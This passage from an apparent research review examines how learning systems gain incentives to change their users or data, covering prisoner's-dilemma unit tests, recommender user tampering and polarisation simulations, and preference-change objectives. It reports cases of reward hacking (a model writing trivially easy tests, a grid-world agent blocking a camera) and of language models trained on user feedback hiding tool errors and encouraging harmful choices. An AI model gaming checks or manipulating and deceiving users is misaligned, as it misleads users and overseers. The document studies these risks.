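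| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | copies 1 over 2 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies 2 over 1 |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over 2 |
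| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over 2 |

From round 7 all the learners are back at 0. Defecting raises a learner's score once, spreads to one other learner and then dies out, because a defector's past defection soon lowers its own score. A lone cooperator among defectors, by contrast, scores −1 in its first round, and the outer loop overwrites it before it can benefit. So with an interval of one step, selection in this simplified example can preserve cooperation but can't start it. In the actual experiments the learners began with random probabilities, so some cooperated often from the start.

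To see whether a longer time scale is enough by itself, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that also uses REINFORCE and maximises the summed reward over the last T steps. This setup failed the test only when T was greater than 1. Population-based training is therefore not the only kind of outer loop that can reveal the incentive. (Rotating the learners through different copies of the environment, a remedy called context swapping, greatly reduced the failures in both unit tests.)

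### A failure without an outer loop

Correlation alone can also cause a failure in a learner that has no outer loop and a discount factor (γ) of 0. Q-learning keeps an estimate, called a *Q-value*, of how good each action is. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, with γ at 0, a Q-value is the average of the rewards that immediately followed the action. Their learner took the action with the higher Q-value 90 per cent of the time and chose at random otherwise.

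If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would defect. But suppose that any action is a repeat of the previous one with probability w. Then a defection follows a defection with probability w and a cooperation with probability 1 − w, so its average reward is

Q(defect) = w · (−1/2) + (1 − w) · (1/2) = 1/2 − w.

For cooperating it is

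Q(cooperate) = w · 0 + (1 − w) · (−1) = w − 1.

The two are equal at w = 3/4. Above that, cooperating looks better on average, although defecting would still raise the reward in any given round.

The repeats occur because the learner favours one action for a while, then switches to the other. Most of the cooperations in its history come from stretches when it was mainly cooperating, and many of the defections come from stretches when it was mainly defecting. The averages combine these stretches, so each action's average reward also reflects the effects of the actions taken around it. REINFORCE avoids this because it weights each reward using the action probabilities at the time.

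Of the five runs in the paper's main figure, two learned to defect and three failed to, and kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In the failing runs, both Q-values hovered around −0.07. If each action averages −0.07, so does the learner's overall reward. That reward is (p − 1)/2, where p is the cooperation rate, so p = 0.86, which agrees well with the observed rate. The Q-values also imply that about 93 per cent of cooperations followed a cooperation, but only 57 per cent of defections followed a defection.

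The tie between the Q-values sustains itself. While the learner is cooperating, it occasionally defects at random and receives 1/2 each time, which raises the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the one for cooperating, the learner starts to defect regularly and receives −1/2 for every defection after the first, which lowers the average again.

However, this failure occurred only when the learner had a particular kind of start. Krueger and colleagues gave it one invented memory, of defecting after a defection and getting −1/2, and started it in the state that follows a cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. Even with it, only 10 of 30 runs failed, including the three in the main figure. The failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps as well as in the standard 3,000. These runs show that a discount factor of 0 can fail to hide the incentive from a Q-learner,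 but they are not evidence that it usually does.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues develop a theory of such cases in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). They study environments that respond to a learner's policy as well as its individual actions. The term "Newcomblike" comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a second, smaller prize alone. Once the boxes are in place, taking both prizes is always better than taking only the closed box, but players who would take both find the closed box empty.

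The unit test has the same structure. For a learner that cooperates with fixed probability p, the expected rewards are p − 1 for cooperating and p − 1/2 for defecting. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, if p is the probability of leaving the smaller prize, the expected rewards are 10p for leaving it and 10p + 5 for taking it. Dividing these by 10 and subtracting 1 gives the rewards in the unit test.

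Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that it takes only actions that are best given that the learner follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both prizes, which corresponds to always defecting. The theorem assumes that the learner tries every action infinitely often while its random choices fade away, whereas the learner in the unit test went on exploring 10 per cent of the time. But the reasoning carries over, and it fits the experiments, in which the learner kept changing its policy and spent most of its time cooperating. A learner that stops exploring may keep cooperating for good, because it never observes what defecting would earn.

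Bell and colleagues give recommenders as a real-world example. Someone may skip a cat video they would enjoy because they know watching it will fill their recommendations with cats. Whether a recommendation succeeds then depends on both the video and what the system tends to do afterwards.

### A simulated news site

The unit tests establish that training methods differ, but they contain no users. Krueger and colleagues therefore also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type x has a *loyalty*, g(x), which governs how often users of that type visit, and an interest W(x, y) in each type of article y. At every step:

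- The simulation draws a visitor, with probabilities proportional to e raised to each type's loyalty.
- The recommender picks an article type for the top position, and the visitor then clicks on an article according to their interests.
- The loyalty of the visitor's type changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article, so it rises if the type likes the article and falls if it dislikes it.
- The type's interest in the top article rises by 0.003, after which the simulation rescales the type's interests so that their squares add up to 1.

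The loyalty rule produces a covariate shift, and the interest rule produces a concept shift. Interest in the top article goes up whether or not anyone clicks on it, while the rescaling shrinks the type's other interests. The loyalty rule is self-reinforcing because types that visit more often get more updates. A hundred visits with an interest close to 1 add about 3 to a type's loyalty, which makes it about 20 times as likely to visit relative to the others. After a few hundred steps, a single type typically made up nearly the whole audience.

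Krueger and colleagues stress that all of this is built into the model, which they call an extremely crude representation of reality. A recommender that chose articles at random would also change these users. The simulation can show whether an outer loop makes them change more.

The recommender was a small neural network that learned from each click to predict what a given type of user would choose. It filled the top position by sampling from its predictions. In each of 20 trials, Krueger and colleagues trained 20 learners with selection and 20 without, using the same random seeds and starting populations. In the group with selection, the outer loop replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. It did not change the hyperparameters, so selection was the only difference between the two groups.

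Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, the mix of users change faster, and interests change faster and further. These results alone don't show that the selected learners were exploiting the incentive. A more accurate recommender more often puts something the visitor likes at the top, which raises loyalty. Faster learning would therefore speed up the change in the audience even if no learner gained from that change.

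Comparing learners with the same accuracy is therefore more informative. Krueger and colleagues measured concept shift by the angle between a user type's original and current interests, and covariate shift by how far the mix of user types had moved from the original mix. The selected learners had caused less of both kinds of shift than the others when accuracy was below about 60 per cent, but more when it was higher. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive that selection reveals.

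That reading is plausible, but the comparison doesn't control for time. Shifts accumulate with every step, and the selected learners reached any given accuracy earlier, which may fully explain their smaller effect at low accuracy. The extra shift at high accuracy is harder to explain this way, though it also comes from averages over learners at different stages of training.

The published details are also inconsistent. The appendix uses the same exponential rule to turn interests into click probabilities as it does for loyalties. Under that rule, a user interested in only one topic would click on it 23 per cent of the time, because nine other topics compete for the click and no interest can exceed 1. Accuracies above 60 per cent would then be impossible, so the simulation must have scaled the interests up or departed from the printed formula in some other way.

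The result also depends on the chosen rates. It held as long as the starting mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues suspect that selection has less effect when tastes change rapidly, because the learner must then revise its predictions, whereas it can keep them when the audience changes instead. If so, the simulation is better evidence that selection can favour losing unpredictable users than that it can favour changing users' tastes.

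### Outer loops in current training

Developers usually call a natural unit of training, such as one conversation or one game, an *episode*, and assume that the learner has no reason to look beyond it. Carlsmith calls this the "intuitive episode" and contrasts it with the "incentivized episode", the period over which training pressures the model to optimise. The two can differ. In Carlsmith's example, a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft, and the developers then keep the agent that did best in the last game. If an agent could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one, this selection would favour doing so, even though every update treated each game separately.

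Human choices can also form an outer loop. Researchers try several learning algorithms and keep the one that works best, much as the engineer in the coin example ships whichever model wins a live test. Carlsmith expects such pressures to be weak compared with gradient descent. For a recommender, their strength probably depends on how many versions its developers compare and whether each version runs long enough to benefit from the changes it causes in users.

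Recent work has added outer loops to language model training, but very little of it tests for this incentive. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) trains eight copies of a model in parallel. A copy that falls far enough behind receives the parameters of a stronger one, and then its settings change at random. On four benchmarks of reasoning and tool use, this method beat eight independent runs with the same computing budget. The outer loop scores the models on a fixed set of validation tasks. A model's earlier answers can't make those tasks easier, so there is no incentive to shift the data. Scores from live users would create that incentive, but eight learners might still be too few to reveal it, given how much population size mattered in the unit tests.

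In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tune models with billions of parameters using another population method, which tests randomly altered copies of a model and moves its parameters towards those that score well. They report that it works better than reinforcement learning when rewards arrive late. It therefore seems well suited to picking up the delayed rewards that come from changing a user, although they also report less *reward hacking* (getting a high reward in ways the designers didn't want). They didn't test either result with users who change in response to the model.

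*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) extends learning across episodes by letting a model keep the record of its earlier attempts at a task. But the environment resets before each attempt, so the model can't use one attempt to give the next an easier starting point.

The closest recent experiments vary the time scale over which rewards are credited. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model to solve programming problems in two steps. The model was rewarded first for writing correct test cases, then for writing code that passed them. They compared two versions of the training with identical rewards. One used ordinary reinforcement learning, which also credits the test-writing step with the reward for the code that follows, while the other credited each step only with its own reward.

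The model with the longer horizon learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. It earned more reward than the myopic model, but its code did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both models wrote such easy tests during training, but only the longer horizon reinforced the behavior. In a small grid world, an agent could block a camera to get rewarded twice for the same job, and a longer horizon also made it more likely to do so.

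These results, from a modern language model, support the idea that myopic training hides a learner's incentive to make its own later task easier. They don't show whether an outer loop would reveal that incentive again, because Farquhar and colleagues changed the horizon inside the learner and didn't select among learners.

Krueger has proposed running the prisoner's dilemma test on language models. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* explains that this is difficult because the test evaluates learning algorithms, and a pretrained model is the product of one. If a researcher describes the game in a prompt and the model cooperates, it may only be imitating the far-sighted people in its training data, and a different prompt might change its answer. Fine-tuning the model on the game with a discount factor of 0 would be more informative. Krueger would treat cooperation after such training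 as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. But the original paper is probably in the training data, so a capable model might recognise the test and defect for that reason.

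## Reinforcement learning that gives up early clicks to change the user

Reinforcement learning with a long horizon reveals the incentive to change users without an outer loop. Training credits each recommendation with later clicks, including clicks that come only because the recommendation changed the user. A learner can therefore get more clicks overall by accepting fewer at first, as it does with topic B in the two-topic example. Before training, a developer can check whether a design allows this by drawing a graph of what affects what.

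### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse such designs with *causal influence diagrams*. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to its own start. There are three kinds of node:

- *Decision nodes* stand for the agent's choices. Arrows into them show what the agent observes before it chooses.
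- *Chance nodes* stand for the rest of the environment, such as a user's opinions.
- *Utility nodes* stand for the rewards, whose expected sum the agent maximises.

In the recommender example, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is the number of clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because people click more on posts that suit them. Another runs from the posts to the user's later opinions, and a third runs from those opinions to the clicks.

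An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable when its action can change its reward by way of that variable. The formal definition isolates this route with a thought experiment. Suppose the system shows the posts it would have chosen anyway, but the user's opinion is what it would have been after some other choice of posts, d. Write X for the opinion, X_d for its value after d, and U for the total reward. There is an incentive over X if, for every optimal policy,

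E[U with X replaced by X_d] ≠ E[U],

given what the system observes. The posts are the same on both sides, so any difference in clicks must come through the opinion.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits such an incentive over X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least some numbers that fit the diagram. When there is a path, whether the incentive exists depends on those numbers, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it is. Drawing the diagram correctly also requires knowing which variables affect which.

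The rule leaves out the user's original opinions, which affect clicks but which the system can't change. It also leaves out pure by-products, such as a user losing interest in a topic the system would never have shown.

### The path through a hidden opinion

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) draw a diagram with one decision per time step. The system observes a state, which is a record of recent recommendations and clicks. It makes a recommendation, the record changes, and the system receives a reward if the new record contains another click.

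They argue that this record can't tell the whole story. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system sees two identical states, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for each user's opinions and interests, with an arrow to the next state. It also needs an arrow into that variable from the previous recommendation, since what people read may change what interests them. These two arrows complete a path:

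recommendation now → opinion at the next step → record of clicks after the next recommendation → next reward

Designers want the shorter path, which runs from the recommendation to the record of clicks to the reward and bypasses the user's opinion.

The diagram also shows that the reward for the current recommendation depends on the opinion the user held before seeing it. A myopic learner, which counts only that reward, therefore can't increase it by using the recommendation to change the user's opinion. If the learner also counts the next step's reward, there is a path from the recommendation to that reward through the user's changed opinion.

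Kasirzadeh and Evans use *user tampering* to mean that a recommender manipulates a user's opinions through its recommendations in order to get more engagement in the long run. They define two versions of it:

- Tampering is *learnable* if the system can change the hidden opinion and some such change would raise its expected reward.
- A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, its learned policy makes a different recommendation from the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

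These two definitions correspond roughly to a revealed incentive and a pursued one. The second definition is a version of the test that retrains a learner after removing its influence on users. Unlike that test, it compares choices in every state, not only the first, so it also covers the myopic learner that tries topic B at random and then keeps showing it. A policy that accepts fewer clicks now and recovers them later is much stronger evidence.

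### Tampering with the transitions

Earlier research had concentrated on a related problem, reward-function tampering. In that problem, the agent scores outcomes with a reward function whose parameters it estimates as it goes, and its actions can distort the estimate. The agent's actions don't affect the parameter values the designers intended, but the agent gains by moving its estimate away from them.

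Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the user is part of the recommender's environment, not its reward function. The user's response determines whether a recommendation earns a reward, but the reward function is the fixed rule that turns a click into a 1, and the recommender doesn't change it. Changing the user changes the *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state. There is also no fixed "intended" opinion to return to, because each recommendation may alter the user's opinion.

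This difference rules out three designs from the earlier work: agents that plan for later changes in their own reward function, agents that infer the intended parameters directly from evidence, and agents that use the parameters they would have inferred if they had behaved differently. All three assume that the hidden parameters don't affect the next state. That assumption fails in a recommender, because opinions affect clicks and clicks make up the state. A developer could satisfy it by deleting the clicks from the state, but then the learner couldn't connect its recommendations with their results.

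*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) makes a similar point about the assumptions behind work on reward tampering. It proposes objectives that leave out effects passing through *delicate state*, which means parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a person's tastes.

In a fourth design, which could carry over in principle, the developer models the user's tastes at the start and rewards the system for the clicks this model predicts, not for actual clicks. Everitt and colleagues propose the same change for their example, because the reward then no longer depends on the user's changed opinion. It works only if the model predicts what the *original* user would click on. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for their own reasons. Someone who became interested in politics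 independently of the system would still see very little political content, because the system would still be catering to their earlier tastes.

### A simulation with 30 recommendations

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a standard learner would find the path. In each episode, it made 30 recommendations to one simulated user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The five types of user started with these click probabilities:

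| User | Left source | Centre source | Right source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user received a right-wing post, the simulation multiplied their click probability for left-wing posts by a *polarisation factor*, p. Left-wing posts likewise raised right-wing users' click probability for right-wing posts by the same rule, and the centrist user's click probabilities stayed fixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans specify p only as a random number with a mean above 1. They capped click probabilities at 0.75 because they thought it unrealistic for users to click on everything from their own side.

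A small effect is enough to create the incentive. For the strong left user, one right-wing post at the start costs 0.3 expected clicks compared with a left-wing post. It then adds 0.4(p − 1) to the expected clicks from each of the 29 posts that follow, if they are all left-wing. The sacrifice pays when

29 × 0.4(p − 1) > 0.3,

which means p above about 1.026. If the episode had only two posts, p would have to exceed 1.75.

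The learner used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each action in each state. The state consisted of six counts: the number of recommendations and clicks for each source. The discount factor was 0.999, so the thirtieth reward carried 97 per cent of the weight of the first. Each training episode used one of the five users at random, and the learner had to infer the user's type from the clicks. After training, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user.

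With the left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases:

1. During roughly the first quarter of the episode, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning.
2. During the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them.
3. During the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often.

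It treated right-wing users the opposite way. It showed the centrist user mainly what they already preferred. The three phases also appeared with four users who were not in its training, including one who began with a probability of 0.5 for one side's posts and 0.05 for everything else.

The most persuasive part of the result is that the learner pushed left-wing and right-wing users in different directions. This shows it had learned, from clicks alone, which posts would change which users. If it had only found that one side's posts got more clicks, it would have pushed everyone the same way.

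The learned policy's rewards are less impressive, since a simple baseline got about as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the policy with this baseline and with a recommender that always chose at random. They modelled the baseline on a *bandit* algorithm, which tries different options to learn which gives the most reward. It chose at random for the first ten posts, then kept to whichever source had the highest click rate so far. They find the result worrying because the learner settled on the same polarising strategy each time they retrained it, even though a policy not aimed at polarising anyone would have done about as well.

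The similar rewards also suggest that tampering gained little here, and the cap limits what it could gain. Suppose the second phase lasts seven and a half posts, all right-wing. With the strong left user, the system gives up 2.25 expected clicks in that phase. Even if this raises the click probability all the way to 0.75, the last 15 posts recover only 5.25, for a net gain of 3. The baseline for that gain is the 9 clicks expected from showing left-wing posts throughout the last three quarters, without tampering.

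The baseline is not a clean comparison either. About a third of the first ten posts it shows left-wing and right-wing users come from the other side, so it polarises them too, though only by accident. A better control would be the same learner trained on users whose opinions never change, as the definition of exploitation requires. The centrist user comes closest to this in the experiment, and the learner does not give up early clicks with that user.

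Kasirzadeh and Evans chose tabular Q-learning over the neural networks common in industry because it provably converges to the best policy. However, that proof holds only if the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The six counts that make up their state omit the order of events, which matters because a click on a left-wing post is weaker evidence of a user's original leaning if several right-wing posts came before it. The learned policy may therefore not be the best available, which could help explain why it earned no more than the baseline.

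### Whether opposing posts polarise people

Giving up early clicks leads to more clicks overall only because the simulation assumes that seeing posts from the other side makes people click more on their own side's posts. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, traces this assumption to a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They found a clear effect only among Republicans, whereas the simulation assumes that both sides respond in the same way.

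Sparr's master's thesis builds on an early version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's paper. It also draws on a model in which content can pull people towards the view it expresses as well as push them away. If the model is right, posts that oppose users' views would polarise some users and moderate others. Sparr deliberately rewarded simulated recommenders for shifting opinions, but doesn't claim that this happens now or that current systems could do it.

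A field experiment on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, published in November 2025, supports the related claim that the content of a feed can affect political feelings. The researchers changed how much hostile political content people saw. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that more of it made people colder towards the opposing side and less of it made them warmer, by about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer". Such feelings normally take roughly three years to change that much. The experiment varied the hostility of posts, not which side they came from.

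Neither experiment shows that polarisation makes people click more. Someone may dislike the other party more without reading more about their own. In the simulation, by contrast, the strong left user's click probability can nearly double within 30 posts.

The learner's strategy would change if the simulation made different assumptions about how posts affect people. If opposing posts made people more moderate and less interested in their own side's posts, showing opposing posts would reduce clicks now and later. If people became more partisan by reading their own side's posts, a long-horizon learner would show those from the start. It would still change its users, but without giving up any clicks, and its behaviour would look much like ordinary personalisation. The simulation is good evidence that Q-learning can find a way to gain clicks by changing users when one exists, but only weak evidence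 that real feeds gain clicks by showing people opposing posts.

### How far ahead deployed recommenders optimise

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that practically all leading recommenders that use reinforcement learning can learn to tamper with users. Recent industry papers suggest that this is an overstatement, because many of these systems optimise only for the near term.

Some reinforcement learning can't reward a recommender for changing the user. Generative recommenders, which produce a recommendation token by token as a language model writes text, often go through a final stage of reinforcement learning. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), the model usually proposes a few items in this stage and gets a reward for the one that matches the user's next choice in the log. The user made that choice before the model proposed anything, so the proposals can't have affected it.

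Other systems optimise within a session. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RecoMind*, write that deployment of reinforcement learning in online recommenders at web scale "remains scarce". Their system, developed at Pinterest to recommend videos, uses a discount factor of 0.75, so the tenth reward counts 7.5 per cent as much as the first. In a live test on 40 million users, it increased the number of videos watched by 8.85 per cent and saved by 3.69 per cent, compared with a policy that picked the video most likely to be saved immediately.

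They trained this system in a simulator, with the predicted probability of a save as the reward. This resembles the redesign that Everitt and colleagues propose, but the system can still increase its reward by showing videos that make later saves more likely. This is possible because the simulator adds each recommended video and the simulated response to the user's recent history, then predicts the next response from that history. The live results don't show whether the system made later saves more likely by changing what people wanted or by arranging videos in a better order.

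A year later, Wang and colleagues at Pinterest still say reinforcement learning is hard to deploy, partly because it needs so much interaction data and partly because a reward designed for one part of the site may not suit another. They instead use a supervised method that credits a recommendation with later engagement, which now runs in the home feed, search, related images and notifications. They also tested a reward for new interests, in which an example counted double in training if the user engaged with an image unlike any of their established interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with at least two areas of interest rose by 0.18 per cent. This reward favours a change in users' behaviour even though the model optimises one step at a time. It may uncover interests that people already had or create new ones.

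*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) extends the period to a week by modelling whether people return to images they saved. In a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on such return visits rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent.

Companies want to optimise over longer periods. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) calls long-term optimisation "the next frontier" and describes reinforcement learning as the mainstream way to balance short-term and long-term goals. *SaFRO* (2026), which covers search on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, compares its method with two reinforcement learning algorithms designed for user retention. The comparison uses a simulator that predicts whether people will return the next day.

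Two systems work over much longer periods, and both openly aim to change the user. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes how Spotify combines two models. One predicts whether someone will briefly engage with an item, and the other, a "stickiness" model, predicts how strong their listening habit will become. The engineers hypothesize that recommendations make people more satisfied in the long run by helping them form such habits over months of listening. In repeated live tests, the system increased engagement with the app.

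In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues at Kuaishou (2025) apply reinforcement learning to the whole relationship between a user and an author. The system is rewarded for clicks, longer views, follows and gifts, and its designers want it to lead users from clicks to gifts. Training over such a long horizon is hard because the researchers could link one interaction to the next in the logs only 47 per cent of the time, so they trained a second model to predict the missing next states. In live tests, user satisfaction and the platform's profits were both higher than with the methods they compared it with. These gains are equally consistent with a system that accepts fewer clicks at first to build an attachment and with one that is better at finding authors people already like.

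## Language models trained on their users' approval

The usual method for training a chatbot on people's approval is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare or rate the chatbot's answers, and a second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict their judgements. Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

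Developers have mostly paid annotators to rate models' answers. Ratings from users are free and show what customers like, but they come from the people the answers are supposed to help. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators tend to share. A conversation with a user reveals something about that user, so the model can tailor its answer to that person's weaknesses.

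An assistant can win approval, without changing anyone, from people who already give it too easily, for example because they like flattery. This resembles a recommender finding out which users click on gossip. An assistant can also change people so that they approve more of what it does later, as showing topic B does in the two-topic example. Most of the evidence about language models concerns the first case.

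### When the person who scores the answer changes

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a single reward function, which gives each step the same score whoever the person has become by then. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP) consists of:

- a set of states *s*, such as the conversation so far
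- a set of *cognitive states* θ, which cover everything about the person that affects how they judge an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions *a*
- a transition function T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), which gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state
- a reward function R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for every cognitive state θ.

The assistant's actions can change the person's θ through the transition function. Because each θ has its own reward function, the person's earlier and later selves can score the same step differently. If no policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and somebody has to decide which θ's scores count.

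In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. He scores these actions as follows.

| Who scores the step | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob begins with his original outlook and each step gets the score he would give it at the time. Over H steps, doing nothing scores 10H. Always showing conspiracy theories scores −100 for the first step and 100 for each later one, or 100H − 200 in total. Converting Bob therefore gives the higher total when there are three or more steps.

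The result depends heavily on which Bob does the scoring. Over ten steps, the totals are:

| Preferences used to score all ten steps | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Those Bob has at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| Those Bob had at the start | 100 | −1,000 |

If Bob's final preferences determine the score, converting him scores higher than doing nothing, even when there is only one step. Once converted, Bob gives the conversion 100, whereas an unconverted Bob would give doing nothing 10.

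Carroll and colleagues argue that making θ part of the state and using a single reward function does not by itself avoid the problem. The most straightforward version scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step, which is implicitly the same choice as the first row of the table.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

The paper compares eight objectives, and each one either invites some undesirable influence or can forbid too much.

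| Objective | How it scores the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the preferences the person has at each step | Rewards turning people into easier judges |
| Final reward | By the preferences the person has at the end | Does the same, and ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | By the preferences the person had at the start | Can keep people as they were, or still change them |
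| Natural-shift reward | By the preferences the person would have had at each step without the system | Can still invite influence, and gives up on improving how people would change anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, if these develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, one step at a time | Overlooks delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
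| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Requires someone to choose that set |
| ParetoUD | By all the preferences the person could reach, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Initial reward can be unsafe even though the system gains nothing from changing the judge. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he later lost interest, it would draw him back in. The paper calls this *reward lock-in*.

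Initial reward can even lead a system to change the preferences it started from. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike the life once he had it. A system scored by his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although the poet he becomes gives every step −10. Natural-shift reward leads to the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the system had left him alone. (The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues uses a similar reference path, a "safe shift", to penalise preference change.)

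A myopic system can also change people. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will show clickbait if it gets more clicks today, even though users then lose trust in its recommendations. Carroll and colleagues say there is an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy changes the person's preferences compared with doing nothing. This is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it also covers by-products such as the loss of trust, which does not increase the myopic recommender's reward.

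A longer horizon would reveal the drawbacks of clickbait, which is one reason YouTube explored optimising further ahead. But it can also make influencing users worthwhile when doing so lowers reward at first, as it does with Bob. The paper proves this more generally for problems with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average without it, maximising real-time reward means causing the change once the horizon is long enough.

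The more cautious objectives avoid converting Bob by doing nothing. ParetoUD allows influence only if no version of the person would have preferred the system to do nothing. It would let an assistant push Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and a teacher, towards either career, because every possible Taylor thinks staying undecided is worse. With Bob, ParetoUD allows only inaction, because his original self objects to being converted.

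The paper's strongest argument against looking for a universal rule is a second example with the same scores and transitions as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once energised, she wants them always, including when she is tired. Many people who object to converting Bob would be glad of the nudge for Diana, yet a rule based only on scores and transitions must treat the two cases alike.

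One could reply that the ratings are incomplete, and that better questions would reveal how the cases differ. Carroll and colleagues accept that the result depends partly on missing information, but doubt that developers could ever collect everything relevant. Adding up the ratings is also a problem. If the original Bob rated the first step at −10,000, ten steps would no longer make up for the loss. Adding −100 from one Bob to +100 from another assumes that both use the same scale, which the ratings don't establish.

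### Which objective RLHF resembles

Whether standard RLHF resembles myopic reward or final reward depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole reply, it resembles myopic reward, because training optimizes only for the rating of the next reply. If a step is a single token (a word or part of one), it resembles final reward, because the rater judges the reply after reading all of it. By then the reply may have changed the rater's mind by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient facts.

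Training on whole conversations would make the incentives stronger. If a developer added up users' ratings from every turn, the result would be something like real-time reward, while a single rating at the end would be something like final reward.

These comparisons assume that the conversation reveals the rater's cognitive state and that different people change in the same ways. In practice, a reward model blends the judgements of many people in many moods. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that annotators who work under the same conditions may share the same bias. Developers often judge the quality of ratings by whether annotators agree, but this doesn't remove a shared bias.

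### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the first extensive experiments on this problem with language models, published the following year as *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model supplied the users' ratings. The researchers then trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and used the updated version in the next round. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from individual examples labeled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up data better than methods that need two answers to the same question.

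They used four settings:

- *Therapy.* A user describes a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approves of encouragement.
- *Booking.* The model tries to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give bad ratings if the model mentions the error.
- *Advice.* A user is undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
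- *Politics.* A user's question reveals a political opinion, and the user approves of agreement.

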